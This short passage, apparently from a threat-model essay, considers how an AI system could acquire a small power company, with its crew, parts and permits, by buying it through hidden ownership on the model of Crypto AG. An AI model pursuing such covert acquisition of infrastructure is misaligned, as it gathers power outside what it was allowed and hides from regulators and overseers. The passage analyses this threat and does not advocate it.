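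An AI system could avoid the risky first 1,000 hires by buying an existing company. Crypto AG's secret owners paid $5.75 million for it, with its engineers, customers and reputation already in place. By buying a small power company, an AI system could acquire a trained crew and spare parts, and perhaps keep the permits. The employees might notice little change. But the seller, the bank and probably the energy regulator would want to know who the buyer was.
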